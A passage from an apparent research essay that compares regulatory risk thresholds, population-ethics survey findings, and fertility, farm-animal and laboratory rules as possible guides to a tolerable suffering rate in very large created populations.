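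HSE also says that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society finds unacceptable. Its example is the reaction to a railway disaster, again a single accident. In its guidance for major-accident sites, HSE described a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks. It asked firms to make cheap improvements voluntarily and expected larger ones when old plant reached the end of its life. British regulators could therefore recognise that the total risk was too high without forcing a firm to lower it.

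A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences went further and proposed a limit on the number of deaths in the whole country. TU Delft gives its formula as

E(*N*) + 3σ(*N*) ≤ 100β.

Here E(*N*) is the expected number of deaths a year, and σ(*N*) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of deaths varies from year to year. The factor β is smaller for risks that people do not choose and gain little from. For flooding, β is 0.1, which makes the limit 10.

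Suppose a hazard kills four people a year on average. If the deaths are independent, their standard deviation is about 2, and the total is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, which is exactly the limit. If they all come from one flood that kills 400 people once a century, the standard deviation is about 40 and the total is about 123, far above the limit. The formula is therefore stricter on large accidents, as the F–N line is. It also limits independent deaths. If the population doubled and each person's risk stayed the same, the average would rise to eight deaths a year and the total to about 16.5, so the hazard would no longer be tolerable. However, the committee was writing for a single country, and its formula does not specify whether a country twice as large should have a higher limit.

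### The case against per-person limits, and the best defence of them

In *Against "individual risk"*, the legal scholar Adler (2005) considers it a crucial defect of per-person limits that they ignore how many people are exposed. He imagines three hazards that each give every exposed person a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death: a waste dump near 10,000 people, a workplace chemical that a million workers handle, and a substance in the drinking water of 100 million. The dump has about a 1% chance of killing anyone. On average, the workplace chemical would kill one person and the substance in the water would kill 100. A regulator who looks only at individual risk would treat all three alike.

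Adler also documents how common such limits are. When Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1990, it told the EPA to consider stricter standards whenever the most exposed person's cancer risk was above one in a million, regardless of how many people were exposed. But American programmes that deal with accidents generally seem to focus on total deaths. An advocate of a fixed rate can therefore cite American law on toxic chemicals as a precedent, but not American safety regulation as a whole.

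Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, concludes that no moral theory supports ignoring a risk because its probability is low, at least for an ideal decision-maker with unlimited time and intelligence. Someone who wants the best expected outcome weights each possible harm by its probability, so the weight falls with the probability but never suddenly drops to zero. With a cut-off at one in a million, a regulator would ignore a risk of 0.9 in a million to all 8 billion people alive, which would kill about 7,200 of them, but examine a risk of 1.1 in a million to a village of 10,000, which would probably kill nobody.

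Cut-offs may still be useful to real officials, who cannot investigate every risk. Adler accepts this but adds that nobody has a good method for telling justified cut-offs from unjustified ones. A one-in-a-million risk of torment across a trillion created beings would mean a million tormented lives. Saving officials' time is a weak reason to permit that, and whoever creates a trillion beings has the resources to investigate the risk.

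The best defence of per-person limits is that they protect each person from bearing too much risk. HSE's equity-based criterion rests on this idea, and TU Delft also treats such limits as a matter of distributive justice. The EPA's decision about phosphorus plants shows why this protection matters. The agency left the nearest residents with a high risk partly because there were so few of them, but having few neighbours did not make any of them safer. Similarly, a driver is no worse off because a million strangers have bought the same car, and supporters of population growth could argue that a being is no worse off because its population is larger.

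This defence justifies a limit on the risk that one person may bear, but it does not show that any number of people may bear that much. The Dutch flood committee recommended setting one standard for individual risk, another for societal risk and a third by weighing costs, then applying the strictest. In TU Delft's worked example, the individual limit allows a flood once in 10,000 years, however many people it kills. The societal limit is stricter for any flood that kills more than about 33 people, and would allow one that kills 1,000 only once in about nine million years.

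### One in a million in very large populations

The table shows the British figure for a broadly acceptable risk, one in a million a year, applied to populations of different sizes. The last column gives the rate that would keep the number of victims at what the British figure would give for today's world population.

| Population | Victims each year at one in a million | Yearly rate that would keep victims at 8,000 |
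|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10¹² (a trillion) | 1 million | 1 in 125 million |
| 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | about 1 in 10²¹ |

In the largest population, a single year would produce more than a billion victims for every person now alive. The three rows are equally tolerable if only the proportion of victims matters, but anyone who considers only the number of victims must demand the rates in the last column.

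Regulatory practice only partly supports the first of these views and hardly supports the second. The rate of harm that American agencies ignored was lower when the whole country was at risk than when a small group was, but it still meant more victims. The nearest equivalent for created populations would be a tolerable rate of suffering that falls as the population grows, though more slowly than the population rises. How steeply it should fall is a guess, because the largest population in the American review was 230 million, and a trillion is more than 4,000 times as many.

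## Surveys and experiments on acceptable risk and acceptable suffering

Regulators' decisions are only an indirect guide to what the public will tolerate. Researchers have sought more direct evidence by studying the risks people already run and asking them which risks they would accept. More recently, psychologists have asked how much suffering a population could contain and still be worth having.

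### Risks people run and risks they approve of

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the risks people already run by comparing the death rates of various activities with their benefits, which he estimated from the money people spent on or earned from them. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those they have little say in, such as electricity supply. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

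Starr wanted to use figures like these to judge new technology. He counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that number as a criterion for nuclear plants. He acknowledged that deaths were only one kind of harm to society and that a fuller analysis would include disability.

A created being does not choose to exist, so Starr's figures suggest that its creator should meet the stricter standard for imposed risks. HSE's upper limits are also stricter for such risks, but only by a factor of ten.

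Starr's method works only if people approve of the risks they run. Someone may drive an unsafe car because he cannot afford a better one or does not know it is unsafe. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, considered thirty activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. They judged each one's benefit to society, its risk, and how much safer or riskier it would have to be to reach the limit of what is acceptable. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose it and whether they dread it.

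The participants thought most current risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit. The levels they called acceptable did rise with the benefit, as Starr had expected, but also depended on characteristics such as dread. The participants came from one civic organisation and cannot represent the public, but their answers are direct evidence that people can live with a risk without approving of it. This adds to the doubt about HSE's limits, which also came largely from existing risks.

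Starr held that people demand stricter standards for involuntary risks. Newer research suggests that this view may need revising, according to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of a study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein.

### How many people must be happy

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes nine online experiments in which Americans judged imaginary populations. In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of them always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. Participants gave the percentage of happy people that would make it better for this world to exist than not.

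On average, participants required 76% of people to be happy, so they tolerated about 240 people in torment out of 1,000. Only about half of the study's 474 participants answered this question. The others imagined a world where everyone was happy part of the time and in torment the rest, and on average they required people to be happy 75% of the time.

Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among those who judged the mixed population. Across the whole study, women required more happiness than men (78% against 72%). People who were reluctant to relive their worst day in order to repeat their best one also required more.

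If one simply adds up welfare, a limit of 24% implies that a tormented life counts about three times as heavily as a happy one. Participants may have believed that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness, or they may have weighted the two equally but thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that the answers to Study 1a fit either explanation.

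In Study 1b, 356 people received a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. A very mild feeling scored −1 or +1. Each participant judged one of four worlds, with the following average results.

| | Unhappy people suffer extremely | Unhappy people suffer mildly |
|---|---|---|
| Happy people are extremely happy | 72% must be happy | 62% must be happy |
| Happy people are mildly happy | 82% must be happy | 65% must be happy |

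Participants required more happy people when the suffering was extreme, but they do not seem to have used the scale to calculate how many. If mildly happy lives score +1 and extremely unhappy lives score −100, more than 99% of people must be happy for the total to be positive, yet participants asked for 82%. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, about 1% would be enough, yet they asked for 62%. They seem to have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people in every world and to have adjusted it only a little for intensity. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how bad they think extreme suffering is.

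Caviola and colleagues designed Study 1c to separate the weight people give suffering from its intensity. They told 278 participants that the happiness and unhappiness were both mild and exactly equal in strength, so that a person who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The average participant still wanted 62% of the population to be happy. However, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% answered either 50% or 51%. A large minority apparently weighed happiness and suffering equally, while others asked for much more happiness and raised the average.

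David Reinstein, of the research-evaluation project The Unjournal, published two reviewers' comments on the study. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, who works on welfare economics and ethics, suspects that the question's wording affected the answers. Participants said how many people must be happy for a world to be positive overall. If they had been asked how many must be unhappy for a world to be negative overall, they might have said 76%. Someone who gave both answers would weigh happiness and suffering equally, and would regard the worlds in between as neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

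The anonymous second reviewer objects that an average of conflicting moral views may be a view nobody holds. The reviewer also points out that the participants had no experience of choosing between populations, so they may have given whatever answer seemed socially appropriate. Reinstein calls the study a strong start but wants researchers to repeat it in other countries and with different wording. He searched for follow-up studies and found none.

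### Judging one new life

In Study 2a by Caviola and colleagues, 157 people imagined a world of a million people with neutral lives and judged how adding one more person would change it, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant the world would be equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.1. The scores are almost equally far from 4, although the researchers had expected the unhappy person to make more difference.

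The same symmetry appeared in Study 2b, whether the new person joined ten billion neutral people or an empty world. The empty world matters because participants might otherwise have been thinking of the new person's effect on others, such as the burden of caring for someone miserable.

These judgements conflict with the procreation asymmetry, the view that we ought not to create bad lives but need not create good ones. Earlier work by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, also suggests that few people hold this view strictly. Spears asked what was morally relevant when a couple decides whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of his participants chose both the child's life being full of happiness and its being full of suffering, while only 15% chose suffering alone. Neither study shows that people see a duty to create happy lives, since a person can think that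 a happy child makes the world better without thinking that a couple must have one. Bruers has only weak confidence in the symmetrical result, because he expects people's judgements to depend on which other populations they could choose.

Someone who applied the judgement from Study 2a to every new life would accept one tormented life for each happy one, so up to half of a population could be in torment. The average participant in Study 1a accepted at most about a quarter. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a finished population differently from a change to one. If so, a company that created digital minds one at a time could approve every addition and end up with a population it would have rejected as a whole.

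### Preferences as populations grow

In Study 3a, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. Some participants judged civilisations where everyone was happy, and others judged ones where everyone was unhappy. Both groups then judged civilisations where every life was exactly neutral. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger one).

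| Lives in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants' preference for the larger happy civilisation weakened as the numbers grew, and at a billion people they slightly preferred the smaller one. Their preference for the smaller unhappy civilisation became stronger. Their median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was only 1.5 million people.

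If these preferences are right, a fixed suffering rate becomes harder to defend as a population grows. If a population grows tenfold at the same rate, it has ten times as many happy people and ten times as many victims, but each additional happy person counts for less, while each additional victim counts for at least as much as before. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* similarly argues that people generally consider it more valuable to prevent a very large miserable population than to create a very large happy one. It says this difference is likely to persist, and perhaps grow, in populations of trillions, but acknowledges that the study did not include any that large.

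The scores for neutral lives make this forecast less certain. Participants also liked the larger neutral civilisation less as the numbers grew, although its members' lives were neither good nor bad. Several mentioned overcrowding, even though the instructions gave each civilisation several Earth-like planets and ruled out overpopulation.

Subtracting the neutral scores gives an estimate of how much happiness or misery mattered. Between the smallest and largest pairs, the gap from the neutral score shrinks from 0.47 to 0.23 for happy civilisations and from 1.61 to 1.16 for unhappy ones. Misery therefore matters more than happiness at every size, but its effect does not grow. The stronger preference for small unhappy civilisations could come from a general dislike of enormous populations. The estimate is crude because a participant who already scores a small pair at 2 has little room to score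 a larger pair lower.

In other experiments, participants paid surprisingly little attention to the number of victims. In Study 3c, 248 people compared 1,000 people at −100 with various larger populations, including a billion people at −50. On average, they considered the thousand and the billion about equally bad, although multiplying the number of people by their level of unhappiness makes the billion 500,000 times worse.

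In Study 3d, participants chose between a population of 1,000 people at −100 and one containing the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, they preferred the larger population, even though the added people were in near-maximal suffering and its only advantage was a slightly better average. When asked in general terms, participants said it was bad to create such people. Those told to reflect carefully relied a little less on averages, but for the unhappy populations the difference was not statistically significant.

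People also tend to judge rescues by proportions. Caviola and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartels in which participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. This preference weakened on reflection. A limit on the suffering rate may appeal for the same reason, since it is also a proportion. If so, its popularity would be weak evidence that the number of victims does not matter.

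### Creating a world by pressing a button

In pilot work, Caviola and colleagues found that people demanded more happiness when they imagined creating a population themselves than when they judged whether its existence was better than nothing. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) quotes one of the questions from their supplementary materials. Participants could push a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and *X* people who are generally happy, and were asked how large *X* must be. The median answer was 1,000, which means that about 1% of the people in that world would suffer. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that there were 172 participants.

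The victims in this world "generally suffer", which sounds much milder than the constant torment in Study 1a, yet participants allowed a far smaller share of them than in that study. Contestabile suggests that people may think it wrong to cause suffering even when the result is good overall, or that feeling responsible for the new world may lead them to imagine its victims more vividly. He doubts that participants were following a strict rule against causing harm, because someone following such a rule would refuse to push the button for any number of happy people.

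The question format may also explain part of the difference. Participants in Study 1a divided 100% between two groups, while those in the pilot could name any number, however large. Someone who thought that happy people should greatly outnumber the others might answer 90% in Study 1a, a ratio of nine to one, and 1,000 in the pilot, a ratio of a hundred to one. Caviola and colleagues warn that framing may account for some of the effect.

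They also describe a smaller pilot by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people considered a different button. Pressing it would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give somebody else ten minutes of equally intense pleasure, and in the other, it would give ten people a minute of pleasure each. Nobody was willing to press it. In the first version, the lowest number of minutes of pleasure that would have changed anyone's mind was 800. In the second, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

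Fourteen people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the question they answered differs from whether to create a population. The button's victim presumably already exists and would be spared the pain if nobody pressed it, whereas a being tormented in a new world would not otherwise have existed. People might therefore judge a button that creates such a world differently.

In a survey of 99 people by Tomasik, cited by the Center for Reducing Suffering, about 45% said that no number of extra happy years of life would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering themselves. If they applied the same standard across different people, they would not tolerate any extreme suffering in a created population.

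The largest survey in this area is much less specific. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology, asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, about a third ranked minimising suffering highest, making it the most popular aim. We cannot tell from the answers how much happiness these people would give up to achieve it.

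### How the surveyed shares compare with one in a million

The table applies the surveyed shares and two regulatory figures to a population of a trillion. Using the regulatory figures this way assumes that a limit on the risk of death could serve as a limit on the suffering rate.

| Source of the figure | Share of the population | Victims in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, world better than nothing | about 24% | 240 billion |
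| Pilot, willing to push the button | about 1% | 10 billion |
| HSE's limit for the public, over 70 years | about 0.7% | 7 billion |
| American figure of one in a million per lifetime | 0.0001% | 1 million |

The shares from Study 1a and the pilot are about 240,000 and 10,000 times the American figure, respectively. The pilot's 1% is close to HSE's lifetime limit for the public, but this does not mean that the participants agreed with HSE, because they were considering suffering from any cause, whereas HSE's limit is for the risk of death from a single large plant.

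The figures also measure different things. Participants in Study 1a gave the point at which a world becomes better than no world. Someone might think a new road worth having even if it killed fifty people a year, and still not let the builder open it without crash barriers that would cut the deaths to five. Similarly, a participant could think that a world with 24% in torment is barely better than no world, but that nobody may create it when a better one is possible.

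A risk of one in a million is at the other extreme, because regulators stop asking for improvements at roughly that level. Pushing a button is closer to a decision about what to permit. But HSE's duty to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would require making the world safer first, and participants in the pilot could not do that.

The harms also differ. Regulators' limits mainly concern early death, whereas the victims in Study 1a had no life apart from torment. None of these surveys asked people to compare such a life with an early death.

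Judgements about extreme suffering may not apply to ordinary unhappiness. Contestabile uses Gallup polls in which people around the world rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Between 2005 and 2011, about 31% placed themselves below 5. Based on Studies 1a to 1c, Contestabile gives these lives 1.5 to 3 times the weight of happy ones and concludes that suffering outweighs happiness worldwide. However, most people below 5 were only one or two steps below it. Contestabile also discusses an objection from the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that a life rated well below 5 can be worth living.

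Small imaginary worlds also limit the answers participants can give. In a world of 1,000 people, one victim is a rate of 1 in 1,000, so a participant who thought the right limit was one in a million could only have asked for no victims. The pilot also used small populations, of 10 to 1,000 people. The Center for Reducing Suffering suspects that participants would have demanded a higher ratio of happy to unhappy people if the populations had been larger.

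Asking about a trillion people might not solve the problem, because people find very large numbers hard to tell apart. In a study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people offered roughly the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Someone who accepts 10 sufferers in a world of 1,010 people has not considered 10 billion sufferers in a world of a trillion. If she gave the same percentage for both worlds, she might believe that only the rate matters, or she might have ignored the size of the second world.

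An average answer is also a poor basis for a compromise between people with opposed values. A limit of 24% would suit the average participant in Study 1a, but everyone who asked for a larger share of happy people would think the resulting world was worse than nothing.

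## Rules for cases where the one at risk is brought into existence

People in these surveys judged imaginary worlds, whereas fertility clinics, farms and laboratories create real beings under rules about how badly those beings may fare. These rules are the closest existing practice to a limit on the suffering rate of a created population. Most describe the forbidden harm without giving a number, and the few numbers involved are far above one in a million.

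### The welfare test in British fertility clinics

Section 13(5) of the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 bars a clinic from treating a woman until it has taken account of the welfare of any child who may be born as a result, and of any other child whom the birth may affect. The Act originally mentioned the child's need for a father, but Parliament changed this in 2008 to a need for "supportive parenting", according to the official notes on the change, *Welfare of the Child*. The duty does not cover treatments in which a couple use their own sperm and eggs and conceive inside the woman's body.

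The Act does not specify how good the child's life must be. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), gives clinics guidance on that. In a letter to clinics, HFEA (2005) introduced a presumption in favour of treatment. A clinic should provide treatment unless there is evidence that the child, or an existing child of the family, is likely to suffer serious medical, physical or psychological harm.

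A clinic should refuse treatment if it concludes that a child is likely to be at risk of significant harm or neglect, according to the text proposed for approval by HFEA's members in Barton (2018), *Code of Practice 9th edition*. The text covers the parents' circumstances, such as violence in the home, and any medical history that makes a serious condition in the child likely. HFEA's *Read the Code of Practice* lists the 9th edition, in force since January 2019, as the latest version. HFEA's *Revision control sheet* (2023) records later changes to other paragraphs of the welfare guidance but none to those described here.

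"Likely to be at risk of significant harm" is hard to turn into a probability. A child with a 1% chance of a painful disease is certainly at some risk of harm, yet few doctors would refuse fertility treatment on that ground. The phrase leaves each clinic to decide how large the risk must be.

In practice the test stops very few people. Patients at the fertility centre in Belfast answer questions about their medical history and home life and fill in a form, which a doctor checks and countersigns (Belfast Trust, *Welfare of the Child*). Sheldon, Lee and Macvarish studied how 20 clinics apply the law (*'Supportive Parenting', Responsibility and Regulation*). A summary of their research, *Assessing Child Welfare Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act*, reports that the clinics investigated very few patients further on welfare grounds and turned away even fewer.

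A clinic needs evidence of likely harm before it can refuse to treat a couple, which reverses the burden of proof under ALARP.

### How good a life a doctor should expect

Pennings, de Wert and colleagues, in *ESHRE Task Force on Ethics and Law 13*, wrote the 2007 guidance of the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), the professional body for fertility specialists. They argue that a doctor who helps a couple conceive shares responsibility for the child, because the doctor intentionally helps to cause its existence. They compare three standards for deciding when to help:

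- Under the "maximal welfare" standard, doctors should refuse if there are signs that the child's living conditions will be less than optimal.
- Under the "minimum threshold" standard, they should refuse only if the child's life would be so bad that it would have been better off not being born.
- Under the "reasonable welfare" standard, they may help if the child will have the abilities and opportunities to pursue what generally makes a human life valuable.

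Suppose a child conceived through fertility treatment will probably be deaf. The maximal welfare standard would rule out treatment, but the minimum threshold and reasonable welfare standards would allow it, since deaf people can have careers, friendships and families. Now suppose a child will probably live for ten years, in pain for much of that time but with pleasures that just outweigh the pain. The minimum threshold standard would allow treatment, but the reasonable welfare standard probably would not.

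Pennings and colleagues choose the reasonable welfare standard. They say a doctor must refuse treatment when there is a high risk of serious harm, should normally help when the child's prospects are above the standard, and may decide either way when the prospects are close to it. A doctor can also make treatment conditional on a step that lowers the risk, such as testing the embryos of a couple with a high genetic risk.

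For a created population, this standard is stricter than a rule against lives not worth living. It could rule out creating a mind whose existence was slightly better than nothing but too restricted to do anything worthwhile. It does not set a limit on how many such minds are acceptable. Pennings and colleagues do not say how high a "high risk" is, and they advise against screening would-be parents for every detectable genetic disease, writing that "one should not strive for a zero risk".

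A doctor following this guidance would have no reason to refuse a couple whose child had a one-in-a-million chance of a life of torment, no matter how many such couples asked for help. The guidance applies to one couple at a time, so, like the per-person limits that Adler criticised, it does not account for the total number of children who would live such lives.

Pennings and colleagues are more demanding about new techniques. They want researchers to test a technique on animals where feasible and useful, then on embryos that nobody will implant, and only then in clinical trials. Independent teams should follow the children, into adulthood if necessary, and researchers should react at once to alarming findings. Someone who planned to create a trillion minds could similarly create a few thousand first and stop if too many of them suffered. A per-person limit includes no such check on whether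 the risk estimate was right.

This guidance is nearly two decades old. ESHRE says readers should consider its task-force papers in the context of their time, and its ethics committee has begun reviewing them all. Specialists still disagree about which risks to a future child are acceptable and how to weigh them against the parents' freedom, as *The Long-Term Safety of Medically Assisted Reproduction* points out.

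### A one-in-four risk that needs no permission

Couples who conceive without a clinic's help face no welfare test, even when they know that their child may be very ill. A child develops a recessive disease only if it inherits a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. Someone with one faulty and one working copy is a carrier and is usually healthy. If both parents are carriers, each has a 50% chance of passing on the faulty copy, so each child has a 25% chance of the disease.

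Tay–Sachs disease destroys the nervous system and, in its usual form, kills in early childhood. If both parents are carriers, each child has a one in four chance of having the disease. A couple who know this risk may lawfully conceive, and may do so again after losing a child to the disease. If they have three children, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − (¾)³, or about 58%.

The 25% risk applies only to children whose parents both carry the faulty gene. About 1 in 25 people in Britain carries a faulty gene for cystic fibrosis, a recessive disease that damages the lungs. If people pair up at random, both partners are carriers in about 1 in 625 couples, and about 1 in 2,500 children has the disease. British law therefore tolerates a 25% risk for some children, but the rate among all children is only about 0.04%. That rate depends on how common the gene is, and no authority chose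 it as a limit. Cystic fibrosis is also a poor model for a life of torment, because many people who have it live well.

The rules are stricter when parents or doctors can choose between possible children. Under a provision of the 1990 Act described by BioNews, clinics must not prefer an embryo known to have an abnormality that carries a significant risk of serious disability or illness over one with no known abnormality. The provision covers the choice between embryos, but does not itself cover what to do if the only embryo is an affected one.

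A licence condition included in Barton's paper also requires clinics to screen sperm and egg donors, but not partners, for recessive genes common in the donor's ethnic group. A resulting disease would be just as bad for the child whether the gene came from a donor or a husband. But a clinic can easily find another donor, whereas a woman who wants a child with her husband cannot replace him.

The HFEA made a similar comparison when it considered mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have their own DNA, which a child inherits from its mother. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. Doctors can move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, but they may carry a little of the faulty DNA across, and its share may later grow.

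An expert panel recommended mitochondrial donation only for selected patients for whom ordinary embryo testing would be inappropriate, and advised against offering it to women who could probably have an unaffected child through such testing, according to HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016* (2017). HFEA accepted the technique for specific cases. Its *Code of Practice update (April 2017)* (2017) stresses that clinics must tell patients that the technique reduces the risk of disease but cannot guarantee an unaffected child.

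The panel's advice resembles ALARP, since a patient may take the larger risk only if a safer method is unsuitable. But these women could have used a donor's egg, which is safer still because the child would inherit none of the mother's mitochondria. The HFEA allowed the riskier technique because some women want a child who is genetically their own, so the child bears part of the risk for the sake of something the mother values.

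British law also stops parents from reducing some risks. A clinic may not choose embryos by polygenic score, which uses many genes to estimate the chance of common conditions such as heart disease. BioNews reports that geneticists have called the practice unproven and unethical. Parents have no duty to their future children equivalent to ALARP.

### When a child sues over having been born

Courts have considered the child's position most directly in "wrongful life" cases. A disabled child sues someone, usually a doctor, whose mistake led to the child's birth. The doctor did not cause the disability. The child argues that with correct advice the parents would have avoided or ended the pregnancy, so the child would never have lived. Parents can often sue for their own losses in a "wrongful birth" claim.

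In *McKay v. Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a girl disabled by rubella claim damages for having been born. Her mother had caught the infection while pregnant and said she would have had an abortion if the doctors had not negligently missed it. Damages are supposed to put a claimant in the position she would have been in without the negligence, and the judges saw no way to compare the girl's life with never having existed. They also thought such a claim would go against the sanctity of life, and they read a 1976 Act as ruling it out for later births.

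Most courts elsewhere have reached the same result for similar reasons, including the High Court of Australia in *Harriton v. Stephens* (2006), another rubella case.

A few courts have allowed claims by the child. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), a specialist had failed to notice that a couple's first daughter had hereditary deafness, and they then had a second daughter with the same condition. The Supreme Court of California allowed the second girl to claim the cost of special teaching and hearing equipment, but no damages for being born deaf instead of not being born. The court could calculate her extra expenses without deciding whether her life was worth living. France's highest civil court went further in 2000 and compensated a disabled boy, Nicolas Perruche. The French parliament responded in 2002 with a law that nobody can claim to have been harmed merely by being born. The Dutch Supreme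 Court allowed a child's claim in 2005.

If judges cannot compare a life with non-existence, it is hard to see how a doctor could apply the minimum threshold that Pennings and colleagues describe, which requires the same comparison. *Fertility treatment abolish the welfare principle* (spiked, 2003), an opinion piece against the welfare test, calls the law incoherent on this point, because elsewhere it treats existence as almost always preferable to non-existence. The reasonable-welfare standard partly avoids the difficulty, because a doctor need not compare a child's life with non-existence to ask whether the child will be able to learn, move about and make friends.

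The courts rejected these claims without finding the risk tolerable. In *McKay*, the judges decided only that the girl could not recover damages for being alive, a question closely related to the non-identity problem. Nobody argued that doctors were entitled to overlook rubella in one patient out of a thousand, and the mother's own claim could continue. If courts treated the tormented members of a created population in the same way, those members would have no remedy against their creator, and a limit set before their creation would be their main protection.

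### A mortality formula for chickens

European law limits how densely farmers may keep broilers, the chickens raised for meat. *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) sets the ordinary maximum at 33 kg of live chicken per square metre of floor. Farmers who notify the authorities and keep extra records may go up to 39 kg. Governments may allow another 3 kg on farms that meet further conditions, including a numerical limit on the death rate.

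Cumulative daily mortality must have been below 1% plus 0.06% for each day of the birds' age at slaughter in at least seven consecutive flocks from the same house. For birds slaughtered at 42 days, the limit is 1% + (0.06% × 42) = 3.52%.

| Age at slaughter | Mortality must be below | Deaths in a house of 20,000 birds |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 3.10% | about 620 |
| 42 days | 3.52% | about 700 |
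| 56 days | 4.36% | about 870 |

The rate for 42 days is about 35,000 times one in a million, and it covers only six weeks. It is a condition for raising chickens at the highest density, not a general limit on how many may die. A farmer who loses 5% of every flock can still raise chickens at the ordinary density. The authorities may even grant him the extra 3 kg if he shows that the deaths had exceptional causes or causes beyond his control.

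European legislators treated a low death rate as a sign of good management, assuming that a farmer who loses few birds can be trusted with more. They did not decide that the deaths of 700 birds in a house were harmless, or that cheaper chicken made up for them. Governments could also decline to allow the highest band. According to WATTAgNet's *UK sets chicken stocking requirement*, the British government chose a maximum of 39 kg, so British farmers could not earn the extra allowance however few of their birds died.

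Since the condition is a percentage, it stays the same however many birds there are. The European Union raises more than 5 billion broilers each year, according to WATTAgNet. If 3.5% of 5 billion birds died before slaughter, there would be 175 million deaths, but a farmer's right to stock at the highest density would depend only on the percentage in his own house. This condition is the nearest existing rule to a fixed suffering rate for a created population.

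The rate also measures deaths rather than suffering. Better Chicken Commitment's *EU Broiler Chicken Welfare*, a campaign document, describes fast-growing birds that become too lame to reach food and water and can starve slowly unless someone kills them. Others live to the day of slaughter with painful sores on their feet. The limit counts a bird that dies suddenly but not one that is lame for its last two weeks before slaughter. Killing a lame bird early spares it pain but raises the farm's mortality figure, so the condition could discourage farmers from doing it. Farmers who keep more than 33 kg of birds per square metre must send the mortality figures with each flock to the slaughterhouse, where officials can at least look at the birds too.

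A separate European law, Directive 98/58/EC, forbids breeding that is likely to cause farm animals more than minimal or momentary suffering or injury. It also forbids farmers to keep an animal unless they can reasonably expect, from its genes or physical traits, that its health and welfare will not suffer. Read strictly, these rules seem to exclude chickens that grow so fast that many go lame, yet farmers across Europe still raise fast-growing breeds. Much of the suffering a law bans can continue, particularly when the law does not specify a limit, such as how many lame birds would make a breed unlawful.

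### Animals bred to be ill

Laboratories sometimes breed animals to have a disease. A scientist who studies muscular dystrophy, for instance, may breed mice whose muscles waste away. Directive 2010/63/EU, the European law on animals in research, treats the breeding itself as an experiment if the offspring are liable to suffer at least as much as they would from a properly given injection. The scientist then needs authorisation, as she would for surgery on an existing mouse.

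The directive divides experiments into four classes. In "non-recovery" experiments, the animal is under general anaesthetic throughout and never wakes up. The others are "mild", "moderate" or "severe", according to how much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm scientists expect the animal to experience. Breeding mice with a disorder that severely and persistently impairs their general condition counts as severe, and the directive gives models of Huntington's disease and muscular dystrophy as examples.

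Officials can approve an experiment that causes severe suffering. They weigh the expected harm to the animals against the likely benefit to people, other animals or the environment. Scientists must also use as few animals as their aims allow and refine their methods to reduce pain. These duties are similar to the requirement to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), although mice used to develop a treatment for muscular dystrophy do not benefit from it.

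The directive does set an upper limit. Governments must not allow an experiment that involves severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to be long-lasting and that nobody can relieve. Even a very large benefit to medicine does not normally justify such an experiment. A government can provisionally allow one for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons, but it must inform the European Commission, which can require it to withdraw the permission.

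This limit concerns how badly an animal suffers, whatever share of the animals is affected. If a scientist mates two carriers of a recessive disease, about a quarter of their offspring will have it. If the disease causes lasting agony that can't be relieved, the healthy three quarters don't make that agony acceptable. Breeding from other animals so that only one mouse in a hundred was affected would reduce the total suffering, but the directive sets no percentage below which such agony becomes acceptable. In practice, whether the limit applies depends on what scientists consider "likely", and an outcome that affected one mouse in a million would probably not count.

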